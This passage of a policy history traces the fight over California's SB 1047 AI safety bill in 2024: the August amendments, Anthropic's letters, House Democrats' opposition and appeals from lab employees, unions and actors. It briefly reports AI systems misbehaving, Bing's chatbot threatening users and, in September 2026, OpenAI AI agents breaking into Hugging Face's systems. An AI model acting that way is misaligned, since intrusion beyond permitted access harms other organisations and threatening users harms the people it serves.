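| $100 million per 10^26 operations | $12 million | Nothing | Nothing |
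| $10 million per 10^26 operations | $4 million | All of a developer's duties | Nothing |
| $10 million per 10^26 operations | $12 million | All of a developer's duties | All of a developer's duties, as amended |

Under the July text, these duties included a safety plan and a shutdown capability before the run began, a yearly certificate under penalty of perjury, incident reports within 72 hours and audits from 2028. After the August changes, the $12 million startup would have to show reasonable care and sign a statement that was not under penalty of perjury, but its audits would start in 2026.

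From 2027 the state could also have lowered the number of operations. Under the July text, this could have brought the $4 million startup under the bill even if computing had not become cheaper. The August text let the agency change the number of operations but not the $10 million, which would rise only with inflation. The amendment therefore gave only the smaller startup a lasting guarantee. Calvin also noted that people who fine-tuned an open model would count only their own computing, because they often could not know how much others had used before them.

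### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic (2024) had written to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee, on 23 July, about three weeks before the committee acted. The company's position was "support if amended", and it said it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support only if Wiener made all of its changes, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if he made some of them.

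Anthropic wanted the state to stop judging safety plans in advance. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic warned that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong precautions and lock the industry into them. It proposed requiring companies to publish a plan and tell the truth about it, but letting them decide what went into it. A company would share liability for a catastrophe that its poor plan helped cause, even if someone else had misused the model.

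The letter compared this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which could not have prevented the misuse. But Anthropic argued that a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help, and therefore has a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

This is a good argument for imposing liability but a weaker one for relying on it, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a mass-casualty attack could easily cost more than that. The fines would not have added much, since the first fine for a model that cost $100 million to train could not exceed $10 million. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its proposal. It already had a safety policy, so a law requiring every frontier developer to have one would mostly burden its rivals.

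Wiener met three of the letter's six main requests. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and the pricing rules, and made the quality of a developer's safety plan a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. He partly met a fourth request, to limit enforcement before harm occurs. He kept the rule that cloud companies must check the identity of large customers, which Anthropic said duplicated federal requirements. He also largely kept the whistleblower protections, which Anthropic had wanted to confine to false statements about a safety plan and failures to follow it.

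Anthropic's nine smaller requests had similarly mixed results. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the explicit mention of deleting a model as a remedy. They also added an exception for "reasonable evaluation", which addressed the company's worry that the bill might forbid outside testing of an untested model. But Wiener refused to exclude military operations from the definition of critical harm or to remove its vague final category of "other grave harms". He also refused to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days, the deadline SB 53 adopted a year later.

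Anthropic had proposed a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener adopted the $10 million figure but not the percentage. A model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, so 10 per cent would always have been the greater figure. For a $500 million model, Anthropic's threshold would have been $50 million.

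The letter probably influenced the text. Others had also complained about perjury and the Frontier Model Division, so those changes are weak evidence on their own. But the $10 million figure and the link between a company's safety plan and reasonable care closely match what Anthropic had proposed in writing. Wiener also said that the amendments took the company's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times (2024)).

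### "Likely outweigh"

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

He saw three main benefits. Companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, while nothing at the time stopped them from making misleading statements. Liability would depend partly on the quality of the plan. Developers would also have a reason to invest in research on preventing catastrophes. He thought companies like his could manage the burden.

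Amodei's main remaining worry was that the state could use the audits to reintroduce enforcement before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care. Developers did not have to follow an auditor's recommendations. Amodei expected the arrangement to work, but the ambiguous wording concerned him. He also called the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach".

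The letter fell short of an endorsement mainly because Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He offered Anthropic's assessment "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision", then set out principles for regulation that he said would be useful whether or not the bill became law. This was consistent with the July letter, since Anthropic had promised support only if all of its changes were made. Amodei also criticised the bill's supporters, who he thought had underrated the danger of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* described the company's position as "cautious favor", which is more accurate than Astral Codex Ten's claim that it "ultimately came out in support". Anthropic still had reservations a year later, when it endorsed SB 53 and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier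 effort.

Even so, the letter was useful to Wiener. OpenAI sent its letter calling for federal rules on the same day. Amodei agreed that federal action might be best in theory, but he doubted that Congress would act in time because he expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years. The governor therefore heard two leading developers disagree about whether California could safely wait.

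### Who moved

Anthropic is the only major company whose position the amendments plausibly changed. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, also supported the bill in the days before the Assembly vote, calling the decision a "tough call" (Fortune, 2024). But he had long worried about AI risk, so his support probably had little to do with the new definition of a fine-tuned model.

Some opponents softened their tone but kept their objections. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged Wiener's efforts to add "flexibility and clarity", but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's underlying design.

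Most opponents did not change their position after the amendments. OpenAI opposed the amended bill. A Reuters report on Anthropic's August letter, carried by ThePrint, still listed Google and Meta among the critics. Meta complained that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. The other trade groups and the investors also remained opposed.

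The amendments also had critics who wanted stronger regulation. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said the changes had loosened legal liability, although it thought the bill's framework was "still intact". In ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, the critic de Castro e Silva accused companies like Anthropic of watering down the rules and said the bill now dealt with safety only after the damage had occurred. Her claim about safety is too strong, because developers still had to test their models, submit to audits and hold back dangerous ones. But she had a point about incentives, since a developer that skipped its tests without causing harm would have to comply in future but would not be fined for the earlier violation.

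Wiener kept his sponsors despite this kind of criticism. Calvin defended the changes in detail, and on the day of the Assembly vote Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) called the bill's passage "a watershed moment". The most committed supporters evidently thought the weaker bill was still worth having, and they had no stronger one to support instead.

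### What the concessions bought

One reading is that no concession could have satisfied these opponents, because they rejected any such law. The U.S. Chamber's letter fits this reading well. The Chamber objected that the bill was premature and that regulation should be federal, and changes such as a new fine-tuning threshold could not resolve either objection. OpenAI had not asked for amendments either.

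In July, Anthropic attributed the broad opposition largely to provisions outside the bill's "safety core" and thought that removing them could widen support. Wiener removed several of them, and no other major developer followed Anthropic. This counts against the prediction, but not conclusively, because he made only about half of the changes Anthropic had requested, and he made them in the last two weeks of August, after companies and trade groups had spent months attacking the bill. By then, an opponent that might have accepted the August text in April had little reason to reverse its position publicly.

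Another reading is that Wiener meant the amendments to satisfy legislators rather than companies, and there is decent evidence for this. In June, a month before Anthropic's letter, staff of the Assembly privacy committee recorded his commitments to keep working on enforcement, whistleblower protection, the Board of Frontier Models and a home for CalCompute in the state's university system. The August amendments dealt with all four, so a legislator who had let the bill through on those terms could see that Wiener had kept his word.

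The vote itself is harder to interpret. The Associated Press reported that the bill had "squeaked by" in the Assembly (*California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, ABC News), while Senator Scott Wiener's office announced a comfortable 49–15 vote (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The final count was 48–16, and a bill needs 41 votes, so it would have failed if eight supporters had stayed away. The amendments could easily have won over eight members. But opposition in the Senate had grown despite the milder text, so if the concessions won Wiener votes there, the campaign against the bill lost him more.

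A third interpretation is that the amendments mattered because they removed the opponents' best objections and so made a veto more awkward. After August nobody could honestly tell Newsom that founders would go to jail for perjury, that the bill would set up a new AI agency, or that developers would have to switch off models they had given away. He also had a letter from a frontier developer saying the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. When he vetoed the bill, he also announced an expert working group, and he may have felt he owed the bill's supporters something.

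Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, so he was willing to accept any political damage. The objections that still applied after the August amendments also suited a governor looking for a reason to refuse, because he could say that the bill was premature or that the federal government should act instead, and he didn't have to dispute any particular clause.

Newsom does not seem to have been part of the bargain either. Calvin credited the changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and did not mention the governor's office. The day after the committee acted, the Los Angeles Times quoted Newsom's spokesman, Izzy Gardon, as saying only that the governor would evaluate the bill "on its merits should it reach his desk". Wiener had given up a regulator, a criminal penalty and most fines before any harm occurred, without getting any promise from Newsom in return.

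## August 2024: Democrats in Congress intervene

On 15 August, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee advanced SB 1047, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. Members of Congress have no formal role in state legislation and rarely comment on it. The eight acknowledged that their letter was "somewhat unusual for us", according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats urge veto of California AI bill*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report. The timing was even more unusual, because the Assembly had not yet voted, Wiener was still changing the text, and Newsom generally takes no position on pending bills. The signers' own party also controlled the legislature.

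They were also departing from their usual practice. California's Democrats in Congress often defend the state's laws against preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own law on a subject. Two of the signers, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, acknowledged this in a letter four days later. They recalled that they had protected California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act, but they thought AI safety was different.

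### Three letters and two statements

| Date (2024) | From | To | Version of the bill | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Lofgren | Wiener | July text | Put the bill aside for further study |
| 13 August | Ro Khanna | Public | July text | Critical of the bill |
| 15 August | Eight House members | Newsom | July text | Veto it |
| Same week | Nancy Pelosi | Public | Unclear | Opposed |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, copied to Newsom | Amended text | Do not approve it |

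Lofgren, who represented San Jose, wrote first. She told Wiener that she rarely contacted the legislature about state bills but felt obliged to as the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, whose Democrats published her letter. Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. He found it "somewhat puzzling" that she thought the bill was moving quickly, since he had published an outline eleven months earlier and the bill had since passed five committees and a floor vote.

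Khanna, whose district was also in Silicon Valley, then warned that the bill would punish entrepreneurs without dealing with legitimate concerns about AI, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. He and Lofgren signed the letter to Newsom with Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, did not sign it but issued her own statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

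The committee amended the bill the same day Newsom received the joint letter. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that the eight had sent the letter before the amendments, so its criticism applied to the earlier text.

In their letter to Rivas, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, the two members credited Wiener with "great improvements" and praised the new public reporting requirements. They also supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but they still thought the rest of the bill would harm California's economy without a clear benefit to the public.

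### Were there any standards to follow?

Lofgren mainly objected that nobody yet knew how to test a model for the dangers the bill covered. She wrote that developers would have to follow guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and that this guidance did not yet exist. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024) reused her sentence when it joined the opposition two days later, but its version mistakenly referred to "the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not yet exist".

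Wiener replied that in July NIST had published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of such models. Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice-president for political affairs, wrote an open letter to Pelosi and the eight signers, *Setting the Record Straight*. It called the claim "just outright false", arguing that the bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance and that NIST had already released some. But NIST had released only a draft, as Wiener acknowledged, so Lofgren was right that there was no final guidance.

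Her argument about testing was stronger than the one about NIST. Without standard tests, she argued, a developer could not confirm with confidence whether its model could cause critical harm, yet its liability would depend on the answer. This was a fair complaint about the July text, which required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk. It is weaker against the August text, which required reasonable care, because that demands only what a careful developer could do with the tests available. Anthropic had also argued that best practices were immature, but it concluded that companies should write their own safety plans, not that the state should wait. Wiener answered that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass anything.

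### Were the risks hypothetical?

Lofgren wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. The bill was about mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage, disasters that humanity would survive, so "existential" was the wrong word. "Hypothetical" was fair in that no AI model had yet caused such a disaster, and Wiener did not claim that one had. He cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified such weapons as a potential threat from their models.

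The complaint that the bill neglected present harms was weaker. Wiener explained that Congress often combines proposals on one topic into a single package, while California considers them one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, including bills on deepfakes, election misinformation and discrimination. None of the nine dealt with environmental damage or job losses, which Lofgren had also mentioned, but it would be strange to reject a law on biological weapons because it does not address those problems too.

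In the letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed an alternative for weapons, federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. Such controls might well stop someone who had obtained a recipe from a model, but they would do nothing about a cyberattack, which needs no special equipment. The two members also said that a paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had debunked reports of "emergent capabilities" in language models. But that paper is about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and a model that improves gradually can still become dangerous.

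### Would the bill have harmed open-source developers?

Lofgren warned that "kill switches" would ruin the businesses that form around open models, because nobody would build a product on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener replied, as he had to Andreessen Horowitz, that the shutdown requirement no longer applied once a model left the developer's control, and he tightened the wording the following week. Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat the warning to Rivas.

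The amendments did not resolve her other objection, that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it, and that developers would respond by no longer releasing open models. Gandhi answered that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning the model. But this left the original developer responsible for every cheaper modification, and removing a model's safety training usually costs far less than that. The threshold that reassured startups therefore did little for a company like Meta, which published its weights. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had the same worry. Its president, Mark Surman, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* that the bill in effect forbade developers to produce raw materials that someone might turn into something dangerous.

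The August text required only reasonable care, but the main precaution for a developer of an open model is deciding whether to release it at all. Lofgren could cite a July report from the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which recommended monitoring open models for now instead of restricting them. Whether that was the right policy depended on how soon models would become dangerous, which she and Wiener already disagreed about.

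### Should the state have waited for Congress?

On 19 August, after the amendments had met some of her other objections, Lofgren first argued that California should leave the subject to Congress, a point absent from her first letter. She and Eshoo told Rivas that states should sometimes "defer to the federal legislative efforts", because AI crosses borders, only the federal government can negotiate with other countries, and careless rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

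Federal rules probably would have been better, and Wiener had said in May that he would welcome them. But the two members named no federal bill that would have required the same things of developers as SB 1047, and wrote only that Congress and federal agencies were "contemplating" further rules. Gandhi's best point was that a state law would not have prevented federal rules, because Congress could override it with a law of its own. The preference for federal rules was therefore a much stronger reason for Congress to act than for California not to.

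### Lofgren's private appeals and the Assembly vote

Lofgren also used inside pressure. White and Korte write in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that she personally contacted state legislators before a key vote and urged them to reject the bill. Her letter went to Speaker Rivas, whose district overlapped with hers. White and Korte do not name the other legislators or report their answers.

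The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August with 48 votes, seven more than it needed. A senior member of Congress with the relevant committee post and personal access to legislators had failed to stop it. Sixteen members voted no and about as many did not vote, which had the same effect as voting no because the bill needed a fixed number of votes to pass. She may still have changed some of these votes, but the roll call does not record members' reasons, and the companies and trade groups were lobbying the same legislators.

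The vote is not much of a test of the joint letter, which was addressed to Newsom.

### Why they intervened

Expertise is the best-documented motive, at least for Lofgren. Her committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus, and its staff wrote a memo on the amendments that she attached to her letter to Rivas. She was still mistaken about the shutdown duty, however. Expertise also explains the other signers' involvement less well. The Chronicle described them as members of the science committee, but Eshoo had already left it. Lofgren might also have wanted Congress to keep control of a subject in her committee's jurisdiction, though nobody has produced evidence that this moved her.

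White and Korte emphasise that some of the House Democrats who opposed the bill had AI companies' headquarters in their districts. Lofgren was open about her concern for the local economy, calling high-tech innovation the engine of California's prosperity, "particularly" in the Bay Area, and warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models. Local interests would explain the opposition of Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and Pelosi fairly well, but that of the other five signers less well, since Peters represented San Diego and the rest represented parts of Sacramento, Los Angeles and Orange County.

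Gandhi accused the signers of echoing industry talking points, "intentional or unintentional", and the Chronicle also noted the resemblance. Lofgren's example of Meta withholding a model from Europe had appeared in Andreessen Horowitz's letter five days before hers. But Meta's decision had been in the news in July, so she could have learned about it without a lobbyist.

Neither White and Korte nor the Chronicle tied a signer's position to a particular donation, though donations could plausibly influence any politician from Silicon Valley. Money would be hard to interpret anyway. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Mission Local reported that by 2026 Wiener's own campaign for Congress had benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from Anthropic and OpenAI employees.

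Pelosi's motives attracted the most speculation. Wiener had long wanted her seat, and her daughter Christine was a possible rival for it, a political consultant told the Washington Examiner (*Competition heats up for Nancy Pelosi's seat*). White and Korte write that many people saw Pelosi's statement as an attempt to undercut Wiener, but they don't name any of them. Pelosi denied it on the radio the day after the Assembly vote, saying her opposition "has nothing to do with elections" (KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*).

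Wiener did seek Pelosi's seat. He entered the race in October 2025, before she had said whether she would run again, although he had earlier indicated that he would wait for her to retire (Axios' *Scott Wiener launches bid for Pelosi's seat* (2025)). By September 2026 his opponent was Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, and not Pelosi's daughter, but that is weak evidence of what Pelosi expected in 2024. A stronger reason for caution about attributing her opposition to the rivalry is that eight of her colleagues with no known stake in her seat also opposed the bill. Her family's interest may have made her readier to speak, but it isn't needed to explain her opinion.

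### What Newsom got from it

Companies and investors had already told Newsom most of what was in the letters. Some of his wording resembles that of the Democrats in Congress. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) calls the bill "well-intentioned", as Pelosi had, and describes AI as "still in its infancy", a phrase the eight had used about methods for making it safe. Both phrases are common, so this is weak evidence of influence. His objection that smaller models might prove as dangerous as large ones appears in neither of Lofgren's letters.

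The letters were more useful to Newsom as political cover. If the bill's only opponents had been Meta, OpenAI and their investors, a veto would have looked like a favour to the technology industry. Now he could say he agreed with a former Speaker and the senior Democrat on the House science committee. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, had also written that the proposal needed more work. Wiener told KQED that he had amended the bill largely to improve its chances with legislators and Newsom, but his fellow Democrats were making it easier for Newsom to veto it.

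Business groups quickly used the Democrats' criticism against the bill. CalChamber (2024) publicised Lofgren's first letter within two days, under a headline about a "Leading Calif. Democrat". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter and Khanna's statement in its request for a veto, although they criticised the July text, which Wiener had since rewritten. Chamber of Progress and its seven allies cited the joint letter in their own request, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

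Newsom may also have learned from the intervention what his allies wanted. White and Korte describe Pelosi as close to him and report that she praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it. A photograph published by Roll Call shows Lofgren sitting beside him at the Democratic National Convention, a few days after the joint letter. Nobody has reported what they discussed or whether he had already made up his mind. The case that the intervention gave Newsom political cover is stronger than the case that it persuaded him, because cover would have been useful even if he had already decided on a veto.

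### The signers two years later

On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the Biden administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation soon asked Pelosi and the members who had sought the veto to prove it by leading on a national policy, starting with the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported, such as whistleblower protection (MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

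In September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, Mission Local contacted the signers. Most declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation, and said he had been calling for an AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. Wiener said critics had been wrong to dismiss such risks as science fiction.

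After the attack, "hypothetical" looks like a poor description of at least the cyber risks, though the attack was far smaller than the disasters SB 1047 defined as critical harm. The attack does not refute Khanna's preference for federal rules. But Lofgren and Eshoo asked California in 2024 to defer to Congress, and two years later the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

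## September 2024: lab employees, actors and unions appeal to the governor

SB 1047 reached Newsom on 9 September 2024. That day, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their models for such dangers and take reasonable precautions.

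The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google Brain, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than humans. Rob Keele, head of legal at Musk's xAI, and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah also signed. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names, some of them anonymous. It quotes the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 signers worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. With Olah and Keele, at least 39 signers were current employees of AI companies.

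Only the 37 signatories were contradicting their employers, since Anthropic had already told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. The OpenAI staff had the most reason to be nervous. Until a public outcry earlier that year, the company had threatened to take back equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. On rough estimates from the time, OpenAI had more than 1,700 staff and Google DeepMind about 2,600, so fewer than one in a hundred signed at either company. The rest didn't necessarily oppose the bill, since staying silent was safer whatever they thought.

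The statement's most useful claim was that companies could test for these dangers. It addressed Lofgren's best argument against the bill, that nobody had standard tests, and it came from people at the companies that would have to run them. But they described no tests, so Newsom had to take their word for it. Dissent of this kind later became much more respectable. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the federal government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary.

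### Two former employees answer OpenAI

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had already resigned from OpenAI and could be blunter. On 23 August, two days after OpenAI came out against SB 1047, they wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had left because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against the bill.

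They alleged that OpenAI had allowed GPT-4 to be released in India in violation of its own safety procedures, and that it had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also mentioned Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and had threatened users. These incidents are evidence about whether OpenAI keeps its promises, but SB 1047 would not have prevented them. As Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, no existing model had used enough computing power for the bill to cover it.

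Saunders and Kokotajlo responded to OpenAI's case for federal rules by writing that the federal efforts it preferred did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They also dismissed the warning that developers would leave California, because OpenAI had made a similar threat about the EU's AI Act and had not carried it out.

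Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused OpenAI of bad faith, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation. This accusation is less convincing, because Altman had made his best-known appeal to Congress, and someone can want a federal law without wanting a Californian one. But they quoted him as promising that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", with no exception for states. OpenAI strongly disagreed with their "mischaracterization of our position", according to Digital Trends.

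Kokotajlo's main concern was whistleblowing. The Markup (2024) reported that he believed the people building advanced AI were best placed to guard against its dangers. However, whistleblower protection was the part of the bill that least needed his support, since even Lofgren and Eshoo backed it.

### The professors and Elon Musk

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had endorsed the bill in February. On 7 August, the day Lofgren asked Wiener to put it aside, they wrote to Newsom and the legislative leaders together with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and complained that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops.

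Some investors had called the risks science fiction. The four professors replied that, in that case, companies should not mind being held accountable for reducing them. Companies would still have reason to mind, because audits and safety plans cost money even if the danger never arrives. The professors' stronger argument was their expert judgment that some of these catastrophes could become possible within years rather than decades. Few people understood the technology better, but Newsom could also find eminent researchers who opposed the bill, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li.

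The professors also warned that it would be a "historic mistake" to remove the bill's basic measures. A week later Wiener gave up the new regulator and the perjury penalty. All four professors signed the longer letter from academics in early September, so they evidently thought the weaker bill was still worth passing.

About 80 academics signed that letter, nearly half of them doctoral students. Russell and his co-signers acknowledged "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", but they all wanted Newsom to sign it. They also argued against a popular alternative, regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. They asked what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to cause massive damage. It's a good question, since a rule for AI applications does little against someone who ignores the law.

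The academics were also more candid about open models than Wiener, who had tried to reassure developers. They accepted that liability might make companies think harder before releasing a model and wrote that this "would not be a bad thing". Their summary of the bill's penalties was less reliable, suggesting that a developer would pay only after mass casualties or comparable damage, although the final text allowed fines for far smaller harms.

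Musk announced his support on 26 August. He wrote that California should "probably" pass the bill and that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, according to Fortune (2024). His support was valuable because he owned a company that the bill was likely to cover, and because nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

Musk was a much less useful ally in persuading Newsom. He had endorsed Donald Trump in July, and he had called Wiener an "utter scumbag", as White and Korte recall in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. A Democratic governor with national ambitions had little to gain from agreeing with him. Nobody has reported that Musk's support for the bill swayed Newsom either way.

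### Unions, women's groups and parents

In the week the bill reached Newsom, SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, asked him to sign it. The National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women, did the same. The Verge published all three letters in *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024). SAG-AFTRA had about 160,000 members and NOW around 500,000. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), with nearly two million members, and the Latino Community Foundation also supported the bill.

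In its appeal, SAG-AFTRA said it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because strangers had put its members into deepfake pornography and companies had copied their likenesses, though SB 1047 dealt with neither problem. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, argued that the disasters experts warned of would disproportionately harm vulnerable groups, including women. She told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. She also reminded Newsom that women had voted for him partly because of his record on reproductive rights and equal pay.

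On 17 September ParentsTogether Action (2024), which claims to represent more than three million families, compared AI with social media and gun violence. It wrote that parents were always "playing catch up" and that Newsom had a rare chance to act first. Fund Her and NOW also compared AI with social media. The comparison supports acting early on AI in general more than SB 1047 in particular, though it had an obvious appeal for a politician.

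The sponsors, who included the youth group Encode Justice, later counted more than 100 "youth leaders" among the bill's supporters.

### Hollywood

On 24 September, five days before the veto, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter to Newsom. The signers included Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and J.J. Abrams, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). They wrote that they had voted for him and wanted to keep believing he would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

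The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports that Abrams had also given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and that Hamill, Rhimes and others had backed him in the 2021 recall election. But Newsom could not run for governor again, so reminders about votes and donations mattered only if he wanted another office.

The enthusiasm seems to have been partly spontaneous and partly organised. A person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers wrote the letter. But the campaign's website had a page, *Help spread the word!*, that asked influencers to record short videos and offered them talking points or a draft script. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support before the letter came out. Scripted videos can still express sincere opinions, but they are weaker evidence of public feeling than unprompted ones.

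### How large the campaign was

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, reported the largest numbers of supporters in a single press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They wrote that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and that over 7,000 people had signed a petition run by the advocacy group Accountable Tech.

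| Appeal | Date (2024) | Number | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics' open letter | Early September | About 80 | Published list of names |
| Lab employees' statement | 9 September | 113 to about 120 | Tech.co and Axios |
| Hollywood letter | 24 September | More than 125 | Los Angeles Times |
| Artists in support by the veto | 29 September | More than 180 | Sponsors only |
| Youth leaders | By 29 September | More than 100 | Sponsors only |
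| Calls to the governor's office | September | Over 4,000 | Sponsors only |
| Accountable Tech petition | By 29 September | Over 7,000 | Sponsors only |

The sponsors had an interest in reporting high figures, but these are modest enough to be believable. Even if each of the 4,000 calls that month had come from a different SEIU member, only about one in 500 members would have called. The membership totals in the letters were therefore a poor measure of active support. The unions endorsed the campaign, but there is little sign that they mobilised their members for it as they might have for a bill on wages.

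### Whether the messages helped each other

The lab employees' statement lent the actors credibility. The actors cited it in their letter and, in the version printed by Deadline, presented SB 1047 as a way to provide the safeguards that these insiders wanted. NOW and Fund Her also relied on expert warnings. Citing experts gave people without technical knowledge a good reason to be heard on biological weapons. But it also meant that the many letters contained only one technical argument, and a governor who doubted the experts had no more reason to believe it when an actor repeated it.

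The actors offered attention and political weight in return. According to The Verge, this was the first organised celebrity effort for AI regulation that went beyond the entertainment industry's interests. SAG-AFTRA was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly on issues like digital replicas and copyright, and had never campaigned for one so far from its members' work.

Mixing these causes had a drawback, because Newsom had already met the actors' most direct demands. A week before the Hollywood letter, he had signed two bills restricting digital replicas of performers, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters with its leaders beside him. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) introduced SB 1047 as a third bill after two on deepfakes, which made it look like another bill of the same kind. The actors saw the problem, and after thanking Newsom for the two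 laws, they insisted that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone.

The Verge's anonymous source said a few of the actors thought Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that the public would think he had dealt with AI. Others still trusted him. He had to decide on the replica bills by the end of the month anyway, so the timing proves nothing about his intentions, but the ceremony made it easier for him to disappoint the actors afterwards.

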